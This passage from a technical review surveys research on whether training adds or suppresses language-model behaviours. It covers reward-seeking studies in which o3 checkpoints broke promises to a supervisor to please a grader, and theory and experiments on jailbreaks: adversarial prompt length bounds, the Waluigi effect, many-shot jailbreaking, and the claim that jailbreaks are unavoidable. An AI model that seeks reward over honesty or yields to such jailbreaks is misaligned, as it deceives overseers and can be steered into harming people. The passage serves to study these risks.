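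ProRL, a 2025 paper by researchers at NVIDIA, argued instead that base models keep up with trained models only in areas that pretraining covered well, and that prolonged training on other kinds of problem expands what a model can solve. The training kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the model it was measured against, so the trained model could move further from the base model in stages.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, checked 3,404 questions individually, giving the models up to 16,384 attempts on some. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Some of these changes must be chance, since a question that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts may be solved in one sample and not in the next. But chance alone should produce roughly as many gains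 as losses, so it is a poor explanation for losses outnumbering gains by nearly four to one.

The totals hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Attempts per question | Starting model | After ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

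On three other tasks, including a larger version of graph colouring, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues show. Reinforcement learning can therefore make some problems solvable in a practical number of attempts, at least for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Longer training did not reliably help. When Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, its gains on a set of olympiad problems fell from 13 questions at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while its losses rose from 22 to 61. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on training in practice, describes a similar trade-off, in which first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

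*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned selection of problems, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond what its base model does. The count of successful groups gives a reason to expect this, since a model can learn a habit from problems it sometimes solves and later use it to solve harder ones.

Fine-tuning on answers from another source avoids the sampling problem. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$ they tested. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same maths dataset with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36%. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning scored 67%, the base model 63% and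 DAPO 55%. The limit in these experiments therefore applies to training a model on its own samples, not to fine-tuning as a whole.

When the goal is to add a rare behaviour, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning usually sharpens what the base model can already do, though there are exceptions. This evidence comes from open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and a developer with a far larger budget can find much rarer successes. The questions that models stopped solving after training are more relevant to suppression. Nobody trained the models to stop solving them, but solutions that the starting models could find became too rare to appear in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

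### Random numbers after alignment

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) followed a simpler behaviour through each stage of training. They asked two open models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, for random numbers in 15 tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. To vary the context, they began the models' answers in 100 different ways, from "Beep boop! Computing..." to "According to my calculations", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

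The base models' favourite numbers changed with the opening words. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all openings produced the same distribution, which closely resembled one the base model had already produced for some opening. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly raised the peaks of that distribution. The share of answers on its main peaks ended 1.43 times as high as in the base model for OLMo 2, and 1.28 times as high for Tülu 3. The task of picking a number from 1 to 500 was an exception, perhaps because 2,000 answers were spread thinly over so many options.

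Samanta and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot fully escape distributions latent in the base model. It would be safer to conclude that alignment did not fully escape them in these models, since nobody had trained the models to choose evenly. A developer who wanted a model to simulate fair dice could fine-tune it on fair rolls. The method also makes some resemblance between the base and fine-tuned models likely, because the researchers compared the fine-tuned result with 100 base distributions and picked the closest match.

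The study shows that training can strongly suppress what a base model does. Most of the base model's ways of choosing a number disappeared across 100 varied openings, mostly during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The study does not test whether training can add a rare behaviour, since a base model already gives every digit fairly often.

### Reward-seeking

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can build up a disposition comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI. Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do whatever it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards helpful answers, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that wants to help its users.

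To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed by fine-tuning one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents describing the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. The researchers repeated this with an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in a run without safety training.

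| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, which used harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks, the models also followed the grader's preferences more often as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, how often the models followed each one changed comparatively little. In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its training tasks shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

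These results show that reinforcement learning can make a disposition much stronger, but not that it can create one from nothing, because the early checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning and the comparison does not include the base model. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, both checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in roughly 40% of cases. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

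Reward-seeking could still become more common even if it starts out rare, because it can earn reward in many different tasks. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion: the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. This resembles the puzzle games, where a habit learned from successes on some rules carried over to the rest.

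Training effects that spread beyond the training data can also help developers strengthen good behaviour. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used 100 steps of GRPO to reward traits such as truthfulness in the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data, and the model behaved better when prompts told it to adopt a harmful persona. They got much weaker results with other models.

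Højmark and colleagues' experiment also bears on suppression. Two copies of the same late checkpoint were trained on different documents about what the grader rewards, none of which contained examples of a model breaking a promise. The copy whose documents described a grader that rewards honesty broke its promise 9% of the time, while the other broke its promise 87% of the time. Someone who tested only the first copy might conclude that training had nearly eliminated the behaviour.

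## The theorem that a long enough prompt brings back a suppressed behaviour

A prompt can bring back a suppressed behaviour without any further training. The Behavior Expectation Bounds framework of Wolf and colleagues treats a prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, and their theorem gives the number of sentences that will bring back a behaviour that fine-tuning has made rare.

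### What the theorem assumes

For a trait such as politeness, the framework uses a function $B$ that scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). $B_P(s)$ is the average score of the next sentence that a model $P$ writes after a prompt $s$. A well-aligned model averages close to +1 on ordinary prompts.

The blend of a badly behaved and a well-behaved component is a mixture of two distributions over whole texts:

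$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

The model behaves as if it tossed a weighted coin before writing. With probability $\alpha$ it writes the entire text as $P_-$, the badly behaved component, and otherwise as $P_+$, the well-behaved one. In the phishing example, $P_-$ might stand for con artists and $P_+$ for everyone else. Wolf and colleagues motivate the mixture by noting that training data comes from many sources, some polite and some toxic. One can write a model of that data as a weighted sum of its sources, with the bad ones grouped into $P_-$ and the rest into $P_+$. Safety training then amounts to making $\alpha$ small.

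The theorem also assumes that $P_-$ is bad and recognisable. It is bad if the average score of its next sentence is at most $\gamma$, a negative number, whatever text comes before. It is recognisable if, on text sampled from $P_-$, the KL divergence of its next-sentence distribution from that of $P_+$ averages more than $\beta$ nats. If $\beta$ is 10, a typical sentence from $P_-$ is at least $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$.

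### Why a few sentences are enough

Given a prompt, a mixture behaves exactly like someone using Bayes' rule to work out which component wrote it:

$$\text{odds of } P_- \text{ after prompt } s = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

An attacker can therefore build a prompt by drawing sentences from $P_-$. The logarithm of the last ratio grows by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average, so at least one prompt of $k$ sentences must have a ratio above $e^{\beta k}$. However small $\alpha$ is, that ratio eventually outgrows $1/\alpha$. From then on the model writes almost exactly as $P_-$ would, and the average score of its next sentence approaches $\gamma$ or falls below it. To bring the average below $\gamma + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a margin as small as the attacker likes, it is enough to use a prompt of

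$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences. From experiments on models in the LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. With 30 and 10, and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives $(30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10$, or about 3.4 sentences. The odds move like this:

| Bad sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component |
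|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 11 trillion |
| 1 | 1 to 485 million |
| 2 | 1 to 22,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 22,000 to 1 |

The first two sentences of the prompt have almost no visible effect, and then the model's behaviour changes abruptly. Because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences if the bad component were a million times rarer.

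The formula for ideal preference training leads to a similar conclusion. If the base model is a mixture of this kind and every answer from $P_-$ scores $g$ less than every answer from $P_+$, training multiplies the base model's odds of a bad answer by $e^{-g/\lambda}$. With the earlier reward gap of 1 and $\lambda$ of 0.1, this lowers the log-odds by 10 nats, and one more bad sentence in the prompt reverses that if $\beta$ is 10. So under the mixture assumption, some prompts will always make even an ideally trained model harmful.

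The condition on $\beta$ can be weaker. If the evidence in each sentence shrinks as the prompt grows, but more slowly than one over the prompt's length, the total still grows without limit. When it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the length, the example needs at most 12 sentences instead of 4. If the evidence doesn't vary too much from sentence to sentence, most sufficiently long samples from $P_-$ will work, so the attacker doesn't have to find one special prompt. With a standard deviation of 0.35 times $\beta$, the lower end of the range that Wolf and colleagues give, a seven-sentence sample works at least nine times in ten.

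These lengths are upper limits, so a shorter prompt may also work. But the guarantee covers only the next sentence, so a model could begin a phishing email and then refuse to continue.

### System prompts, conversations and best-of-N

Developers often place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. In this framework its well-behaved sentences are evidence for $P_+$, which the attacker must outweigh. With some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that a system prompt of $m$ sentences lengthens the attack by at most

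$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\, m + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}} + 1$$

sentences. Here $\beta'$ is the most evidence that a good sentence adds on average, $\sigma$ measures how much the evidence varies, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Using estimates from one of their experiments ($\beta = 20$, $\beta' = 30$ and $\sigma^2 = 50$), ten sentences of instructions would cost the attacker at most about 20 more, with 90% confidence. The protection grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt, so a developer can delay this attack but can't rule it out.

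In a conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. If a user asks for a racist remark and the model declines, the refusal joins the text it conditions on and makes another refusal more likely. The user must therefore supply enough bad text to outweigh every good reply as well as the model's initial preference for $P_+$. The theorem still guarantees success, but the total length of text the user needs grows with the amount the model has written.

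With best-of-N sampling and a perfect judge, the attack succeeds only if all N answers are bad. The chance of a good answer shrinks exponentially with the length of the prompt, so the attacker needs only $(\ln N)/\beta$ more sentences than against a single answer. At $\beta = 10$, sampling 10,000 answers lengthens the required prompt by less than one sentence.

### Experiments on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract $P_-$ and $P_+$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, Meta's preference-trained model, on statements that express an undesirable trait. This copy stood in for $P_-$, and the original chat model, which already behaved well, stood in for $P_+$. They report two traits in detail, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration.

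On text written by the disagreeable copy, the KL divergence between the two models stayed above about 20 nats as the text grew longer, which gives the estimate $\beta = 20$. The divergence was roughly half as large for hostility to immigration.

A separate experiment tested whether bad text could make the chat model itself misbehave. The researchers fed it longer and longer passages from a disagreeable copy of the model, drew 32 responses after each sentence and classified them by hand. After one sentence, every response was still good. By about the third, the model had begun to misbehave, and its KL divergence from the disagreeable copy had dropped steeply. Fitting a straight line to the first part of that drop gave $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta \approx 3$, close to the number of sentences it actually took to misalign the model. The default system prompt delayed misalignment by about one sentence.

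The match is encouraging for the theory, but the two experiments used differently formatted text. Wolf and colleagues needed the chat model to stay well behaved in the first experiment, so they chose a format it could resist. In the second they chose one that misaligned it. The resistance in the first experiment is a problem for the theorem. If that bad copy had been a component of the chat model with a weight of $e^{-30}$, two sentences carrying 20 nats each should have brought it out, but the divergence stayed high. Either the copy's weight was far smaller, or the chat model was not a mixture that contained it.

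The researchers ran the second experiment on the base model too. It began to give bad answers after a single sentence and got worse gradually, whereas the chat model held out and then changed suddenly. The estimate of $\beta$ for the base model was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value by the same method. (That comparison does not use the figure of 20, which came from the first experiment.)

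Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. A base model's training data includes rude sentences written by decent people, so one rude sentence is weak evidence about what will follow. Once preference training has made the good component almost never produce rude sentences, the same sentence is strong evidence for the bad component.

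A rise in $\beta$ could cancel much of the benefit of a smaller $\alpha$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bad component has a weight $\alpha$ of 1% in the base model and $\beta$ is 1.5. The theorem then guarantees misalignment within 5.5 sentences of prompt. If preference training makes the bad component about a hundred billion times rarer, so that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 30, but also raises $\beta$ fivefold to 7.5, the prompt length that guarantees misalignment falls to 4.5 sentences. With $\beta$ still at 1.5, that length would have risen to 22 sentences.

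The evidence for the conjecture is thin, coming from two traits in one pair of models. The bad text was formatted differently for the base model and the chat model, which may account for some of the gap. The estimates of $\beta$ come from the slope of an upper bound, which may not be tight. The ideal formula for preference training also does not predict the rise, because the evidence in each sentence still comes from the base model's components. Wolf and colleagues leave the question open.

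### Where the mixture assumption can fail

One early critic proposed a counterexample to the theorem and later withdrew it. The counterexample was a model that can write only three sentences, A, B and C, of which only C is bad. With no prompt, it writes A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. After any prompt, it writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. We can split this model into a component that always writes A and another that writes C if there is no prompt and B otherwise. The two components never write the same sentence, so they are perfectly distinguishable, yet no prompt can make the model write C.

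The critic's example fails because the theorem requires the bad component to behave badly after every prompt, and the component in the example behaves badly only when there is no prompt. The critic had read the definition as requiring only a single prompt that produces bad behaviour.

The same discussion produced a better objection, that the result depends mostly on the mixture assumption. A model could ignore its prompt and make each sentence bad with probability 1%, independently of the rest. Bad behaviour would always be possible and easy to recognise, but no prompt could make it more common. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it is not a mixture of the required kind. A component that always behaves badly would need a fixed share of the probability, however long the text, but this model's chance of writing only bad sentences is one in $10^{20}$ for ten sentences and keeps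 shrinking as the text gets longer.

An assistant must use its prompt to be useful, but it could still ignore some sentences, or treat what a user writes as information about the task and not as a guide to its own conduct. Safety training could aim for that. The theorem shows only that such training must produce a model that no longer has the mixture form, since shrinking $\alpha$ is not enough.

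A model could also break the assumption by switching character partway through a text, as when a villain in a novel repents or a scam transcript ends with the victim calling the police. If a model can switch at any point, no component stays bad forever, and earlier evidence gradually matters less. The theorem then doesn't apply, but the model can still be easy to misalign. If the bad character has a 10% chance of turning good before each sentence, then after a prompt that fully establishes that character, the next sentence will still be bad about 90% of the time.

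Wolf and colleagues offer some evidence that real models resemble mixtures. They found that a simple classifier could separate good statements from bad ones using LLaMA models' internal representations, with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 traits. This shows that the models represent the difference, but a model needs to do that to refuse bad requests, whether or not it is a mixture. They also split the model's probabilities for a single next token into a good part and a bad part, but the theorem requires a mixture that holds over whole texts with one fixed weight. Another proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable divides each prompt into a concept and a query, and does not rely on a permanently bad component.

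### The Waluigi effect

The idea that a chatbot contains a hidden bad character was already circulating when the theorem appeared. Wolf and colleagues cite *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a March 2023 essay in which Cleo Nardo described a language model as a blend of all the characters who might plausibly have produced the text so far. The model updates this blend in a roughly Bayesian way as the text continues. The essay is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games.

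Nardo gives the example of a chatbot called Bob, whose prompt has him agreeing that croissants are terrible. A reader who met Bob in a novel might suspect that he secretly loves croissants and is hiding it from the authorities. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. It also takes a lot of information to specify a character's traits but very little to reverse them, so a developer who has carefully described a polite assistant has nearly described a rude one. The conjecture about $\beta$ similarly implies that training a model to behave well makes the opposite behaviour easier to pick out.

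*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* separates the effect itself from two further claims by Nardo. He claimed that RLHF cannot eliminate deceptive bad characters, because they give the same answers as good ones during training. He also claimed that conversations tend to collapse into the bad character. A good character is never rude, so one rude line rules it out permanently, but no number of polite lines can completely rule out a bad character, because it may be polite for a while.

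Commenters on *The Waluigi Effect mega post* found a mistake in the collapse argument. Suppose the good character always writes A, the bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of one half. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the good character, so a B becomes less likely with each A. The chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, which is the bad character's starting weight. Nardo conceded that collapse was not inevitable.

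Some commenters replied that a real model can read only a limited amount of text, so old evidence for the good character drops out. If the model in this example could read only the last ten lines, its chance of writing a B would never fall below about one in 2,050, so a B would eventually appear. But the model would also return to the good character whenever ten A's in a row pushed the last B out of view. Each switch would take about 2,050 lines on average, so each character would write roughly half of the conversation.

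The theorem formalises the Bayesian part of Nardo's essay but not the deceptive character it describes. A Waluigi that behaves well until something triggers it cannot be $P_-$, which must behave badly after every prompt. The theorem also concerns an attacker who chooses the text, not a model that drifts while writing its own. In the conversational version of the theorem, the model's good replies make it harder to misalign.

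### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured how the chance of a harmful answer grows with the number of examples in a prompt. Each example, or shot, showed an assistant complying with a harmful request. On Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model, five examples had no effect for several kinds of harmful request, while 256 consistently produced harmful answers. About 128 examples were enough to make each of five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, answer a questionnaire as a malevolent personality would.

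The group found that, for $n$ examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer follows a power law,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\ln P(\text{harmful answer})] = C n^{-a} + K,$$

where $C$ sets the starting level, $a$ the speed of improvement and $K$ the level at which improvement stops. The same kind of curve describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt, known as in-context learning. If the two rely on the same machinery, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging a useful ability.

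Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised $C$ but did not reduce $a$. Training that targeted the attack, with up to ten examples per prompt, had the same result. In the theorem's terms, training shrank $\alpha$ without reducing the evidence each example supplied. The conjecture about $\beta$ suggests that preference training would make each example several times more informative. These experiments don't show that effect, though $a$ and $\beta$ do not measure quite the same thing. Larger models had higher values of $a$, so they needed fewer examples.

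Anil and colleagues cite the theorem and note that it assumes Bayesian inference. In the theorem's simplest version, with a constant $\beta$, the negative log-probability of bad behaviour should fall by the same amount with every sentence until it is close to zero, whereas under a power law each new example helps less than the one before. If $a$ were 0.5 and $K$ were zero, an attacker would need four times as many examples to halve the negative log-probability. Averaging over many requests could hide some sudden changes, since different requests may need different amounts of evidence.

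Raising $C$ can still be useful, because each unit increase multiplies the number of examples needed, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a model with a limited context window. They also tried two defences that add text to the prompt. Examples of refusals lowered the success rate of a 205-example attack only from 61% to 54%, but written warnings before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. The theorem's estimate for system prompts is that an attacker needs one or two more sentences for each protective sentence, which gives no reason to expect a short warning to defeat 205 examples. The model seems to have responded to the warning's meaning, and not just to how typical the warning was of a well-behaved author.

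Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the Bayesian account directly. They derived a curve from Bayes' rule with separate terms for a behaviour's initial weight and for what the model has learned about that behaviour. They then pretrained small models on text from five artificial sources and fine-tuned them on only one. Modest fine-tuning moved the initial weights sharply towards the favoured source but left what the models had learned about the others largely intact. More training changed that too, and larger models needed more of it before they stopped picking up the disfavoured sources from examples in the prompt. DPO altered what the models had learned more than supervised fine-tuning did.

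Arora and colleagues also compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning had lowered the initial weight of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples in the prompt the weight still rose close to its maximum. This supports the view that fine-tuning mainly changes $\alpha$, but only if the fitted numbers correspond to real quantities inside the model. Across seven fine-tuned models, the Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.163, and three non-Bayesian curves had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. They therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

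Later studies conflict on how much the number of examples matters. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (2025) found no consistent gain from adding examples in open models of about that size. It suggests that smaller models may process long prompts less reliably, or that developers may have trained them against attacks with a particular number of examples. Either would violate the theorem's assumption that evidence accumulates steadily.

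*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) filled prompts of the same length with different numbers of examples. Attack success depended mainly on prompt length and rose sharply near 131,000 tokens, while the number of examples affected only when the rise began. If each example supplied a fixed amount of evidence, fitting more of them into the same length should have made a large difference. Safety training may work less well on very long prompts, which are rare in fine-tuning data.

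The results of *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, fit the Bayesian account better. In all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, attacks succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples increased. Success also rose with the share of examples that were harmful, and the study's explanation is that harmless examples act as evidence for good behaviour. Prompt length alone would not produce that pattern. The two explanations could both be right, with evidence mattering most in prompts of ordinary length and safety training weakening in extremely long ones. None of these success rates measures the full difficulty of attacking a deployed product, which may also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

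## The statistical argument that jailbreaks cannot be prevented

In the Behavior Expectation Bounds framework, a jailbreak is evidence that gradually outweighs safety training. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, give a geometric argument instead. They represent a model's possible ways of answering a request as points in a space, and contend that safe behaviour fills very little of that space, so an attacker who can move the model a short distance will usually reach harmful behaviour. The argument depends on the assumption that harmful answers survive safety training.

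### Concepts and queries

Su and colleagues divide a prompt into a concept, what it asks about, and a query, how it asks. In "Tell me how to bake a cake", baking a cake is the concept and "Tell me how to" is the query. A user could keep the concept but change the query by asking the model to imagine a world without ethical rules and teach an avatar to bake there. An attacker in this framework may change the query but not the concept. Many real jailbreaks fit that description because they put a fixed harmful request in a story or add odd text characters to it.

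In this framework, every sensible prompt has a true distribution over answers, which pretraining is meant to approximate. The central assumption is that the concept in the prompt alone determines the support of that distribution, which is the set of possible answers. Changing the query can make a recipe in grams more likely than one in ounces, but it can't add or remove possible answers.

It is easy to find counterexamples to the assumption that the query doesn't change which answers are possible. "Explain in French how to bake a cake" rules out every recipe in English. Su and colleagues reply that if a query changes which answers are possible, part of it belongs to the concept. This makes the assumption true by definition, but the argument then covers fewer attacks. For example, a request for a film scene in which a con artist drafts an email allows dialogue and stage directions that a plain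 request for the email does not. By the same reasoning, adding the film scene changes the concept, which the attacker isn't allowed to do.

Some evidence suggests that real models make a similar distinction. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,269 prompts that combined the same goal with different framings and the same framing with different goals. They then trained a small network to convert an open model's internal activity into two sets of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. In Llama 3 8B, a prompt's goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal numbers, and its framing explained 18%. Its framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing numbers, and its goal explained 18%.

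The separation is therefore only partial. The researchers intended some overlap, because not every goal fits every framing. Their results support the split as a rough description of how models process prompts, but the researchers didn't test whether framing leaves the set of possible answers unchanged. The results also suggest a defence that the theorem doesn't cover, which is to place a detector for unusual framings in front of a vulnerable model. Such a detector classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly, depending on the model.

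### The pretraining bound

The first theorem in *Mission Impossible* concerns the base model. It is a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of result that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) It treats training as producing a distribution over possible networks, not a single one. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data,

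$$\text{error on harmful prompts} \le \frac{1}{h}\left(\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{prior}) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

The error is the average total variation distance between the model's distribution of answers and the true one. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of answers. $\hat R$ is the same error on the $n$ training prompts, and $h$ is the share of prompts with a harmful concept. The KL term measures how far training moved the distribution over networks from a prior chosen before anyone looked at the data. The square root term allows for error on new prompts and shrinks as $n$ grows.

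A base model with a small error answers harmful prompts much as the world's text does. If 90% of the answers to a prompt in the true distribution are harmful and the model's error is 0.3, at least 60% of the model's answers to it are harmful. A smaller share $h$ weakens this guarantee, because a model can have a low average error and still have a large error on a rare kind of prompt, but $h$ does not directly set the rate of harmful answers.

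That weakness is serious because Su and colleagues estimate $h$ at 0.2% of documents, which they call a loose lower bound. At that value, the bound guarantees nothing unless the bracket is below 0.002, because dividing a larger bracket by 0.002 gives a bound above 1. For the square root alone to be that small, $n$ must be about 125,000 times the KL term. Su and colleagues estimate that the KL term is on the order of the number of weights. At one nat per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 150 times as many prompts as there are tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data.

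The requirement on training error is just as strict. Pretraining minimises KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to the square root of half that divergence. Guaranteeing a total variation below 0.002 this way requires a divergence below 0.000008 nats over a whole answer. A model that is off by 0.01 nats per token accumulates 2 nats in 200 tokens. If the true harmful share were 5%, the bracket could be as large as 0.05, which is still a very small error for long texts.

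Su and colleagues show that the square-root term is below 1, but that is not enough to make the bound on harmful prompts informative. Their conclusion about base models is still right, as anyone can confirm by asking one for a phishing email.

### Safe and harmful zones

The second theorem concerns a model after safety training. If a harmful concept has $n$ possible answers, the model's probabilities for them are $n$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a simplex. The simplex is a line segment for two answers, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner represents a model that always gives one particular answer.

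A threshold $t$ divides the simplex into a harmful zone, where the model's total probability of harmful answers is at least $t$, and a safe zone, where it is lower. Su and colleagues recommend a very small $t$, because an attacker who repeats a request needs only about $1/t$ tries to get one harmful answer.

The attacker starts with a plain request and looks for a new query that moves the model's point towards the harmful zone. The theorem grants a movement of up to $\epsilon$. An attack succeeds if the point starts in the harmful zone or the attacker can move it there. For $H$ harmful answers, the probability of success is at least

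$$1 - M\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\bigr), \qquad a_\epsilon \approx \frac{H - 1 - (n-1)t}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,t(1-t)}} + \sqrt{n-1}\;\epsilon.$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ approximates the share of the simplex that is harmful or within the attacker's reach, so $1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ approximates the share that is harmless and out of reach. $M$ measures how densely trained models cluster in that harmless region compared with an even spread over the whole simplex.

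The probability is over the models that training might produce, so 99% means that the attacker can jailbreak 99% of those models on this one concept. It does not mean that 99% of attempts against a particular model will work.

### Why the safe zone can be tiny

Suppose there are two harmful answers, one refusal, and a threshold of 0.1. The simplex is a triangle, and the safe zone is the small triangle at the refusal corner where the refusal has a probability above 0.9. Its sides are one tenth as long as the full triangle's, so it covers one hundredth of the area. With three harmful answers and one refusal, the safe zone is a small tetrahedron with one thousandth of the full volume. Each further harmful answer divides the safe zone's share of the simplex by ten.

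Adding more refusals enlarges the safe zone. If points are spread evenly over the simplex, the fraction in the safe zone equals the chance of getting at least $H$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $t$. An attacker who can move the point by $\epsilon$, measured in total variation, effectively lowers the threshold to $t-\epsilon$.

| Harmful answers | Safe answers | Safe zone's share, threshold 0.1 | Share out of reach when the attacker can move 0.05 |
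|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0004% | 0.0000006% |
| 10 | 190 | 99.6% | 54% |

As the last row shows, having many possible answers does not by itself make the safe zone small. At a random point on the simplex, the total probability of harmful answers is usually close to their share of all possible answers. Almost all of the simplex is therefore harmful when that share is well above the threshold, and safe when it is well below. Su and colleagues argue that real cases resemble the third row or worse, because people can word harmful instructions in countless ways, more than any hand-written set of refusals can match.

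If the attacker's allowed movement $\epsilon$ is at least the threshold $t$, every point in the simplex is within reach of the harmful zone, and the attack always succeeds. With a threshold of 0.001, the attacker needs only a query that moves a thousandth of the model's probability from refusals to harmful answers. The jailbreak then follows from the assumption about the attacker, without the geometric argument. A model that treated a phishing request the same way however a user phrased it would have an $\epsilon$ of zero. How close training can bring a real model to zero is an empirical question.

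### Whether trained models spread out like this

The volume of the safe zone matters only if trained models end up more or less anywhere in the simplex, which safety training is meant to prevent. There are vastly more possible phishing emails than refusals, yet the aligned model in the earlier phishing example refuses a plain request 98% of the time. Training can put nearly all the probability on a few answers, however many others there are.

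The factor $M$ accounts for this, and it can cancel the whole effect. In the table's third row, the attacker cannot reach about 6 parts in a billion of the simplex. If 99% of trained models ended up there, $M$ would be at least 167 million, and the theorem would guarantee a jailbreak for at most 1% of models. The bound amounts to the fact that the share of models in a region cannot exceed the region's volume times their greatest density there. It gives no reason to think that the density must be low.

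Su and colleagues state this condition, describing jailbreaks as likely unless the trained models are concentrated in "an extremely safe area". In slides about the work, they also limit the impossibility claim to current safety training based on RLHF. The paper's title and the theorem's label, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", are much stronger than either statement.

### The assumption that harmful answers persist

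The theorem also assumes that safety training "does not eliminate the harmful explanations" a model acquired in pretraining (Assumption 4.1). Su and colleagues prove that a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks if these explanations persist, but they do not prove that the explanations persist. Dutt and colleagues later built the same assumption into their definition of support-preserving alignment.

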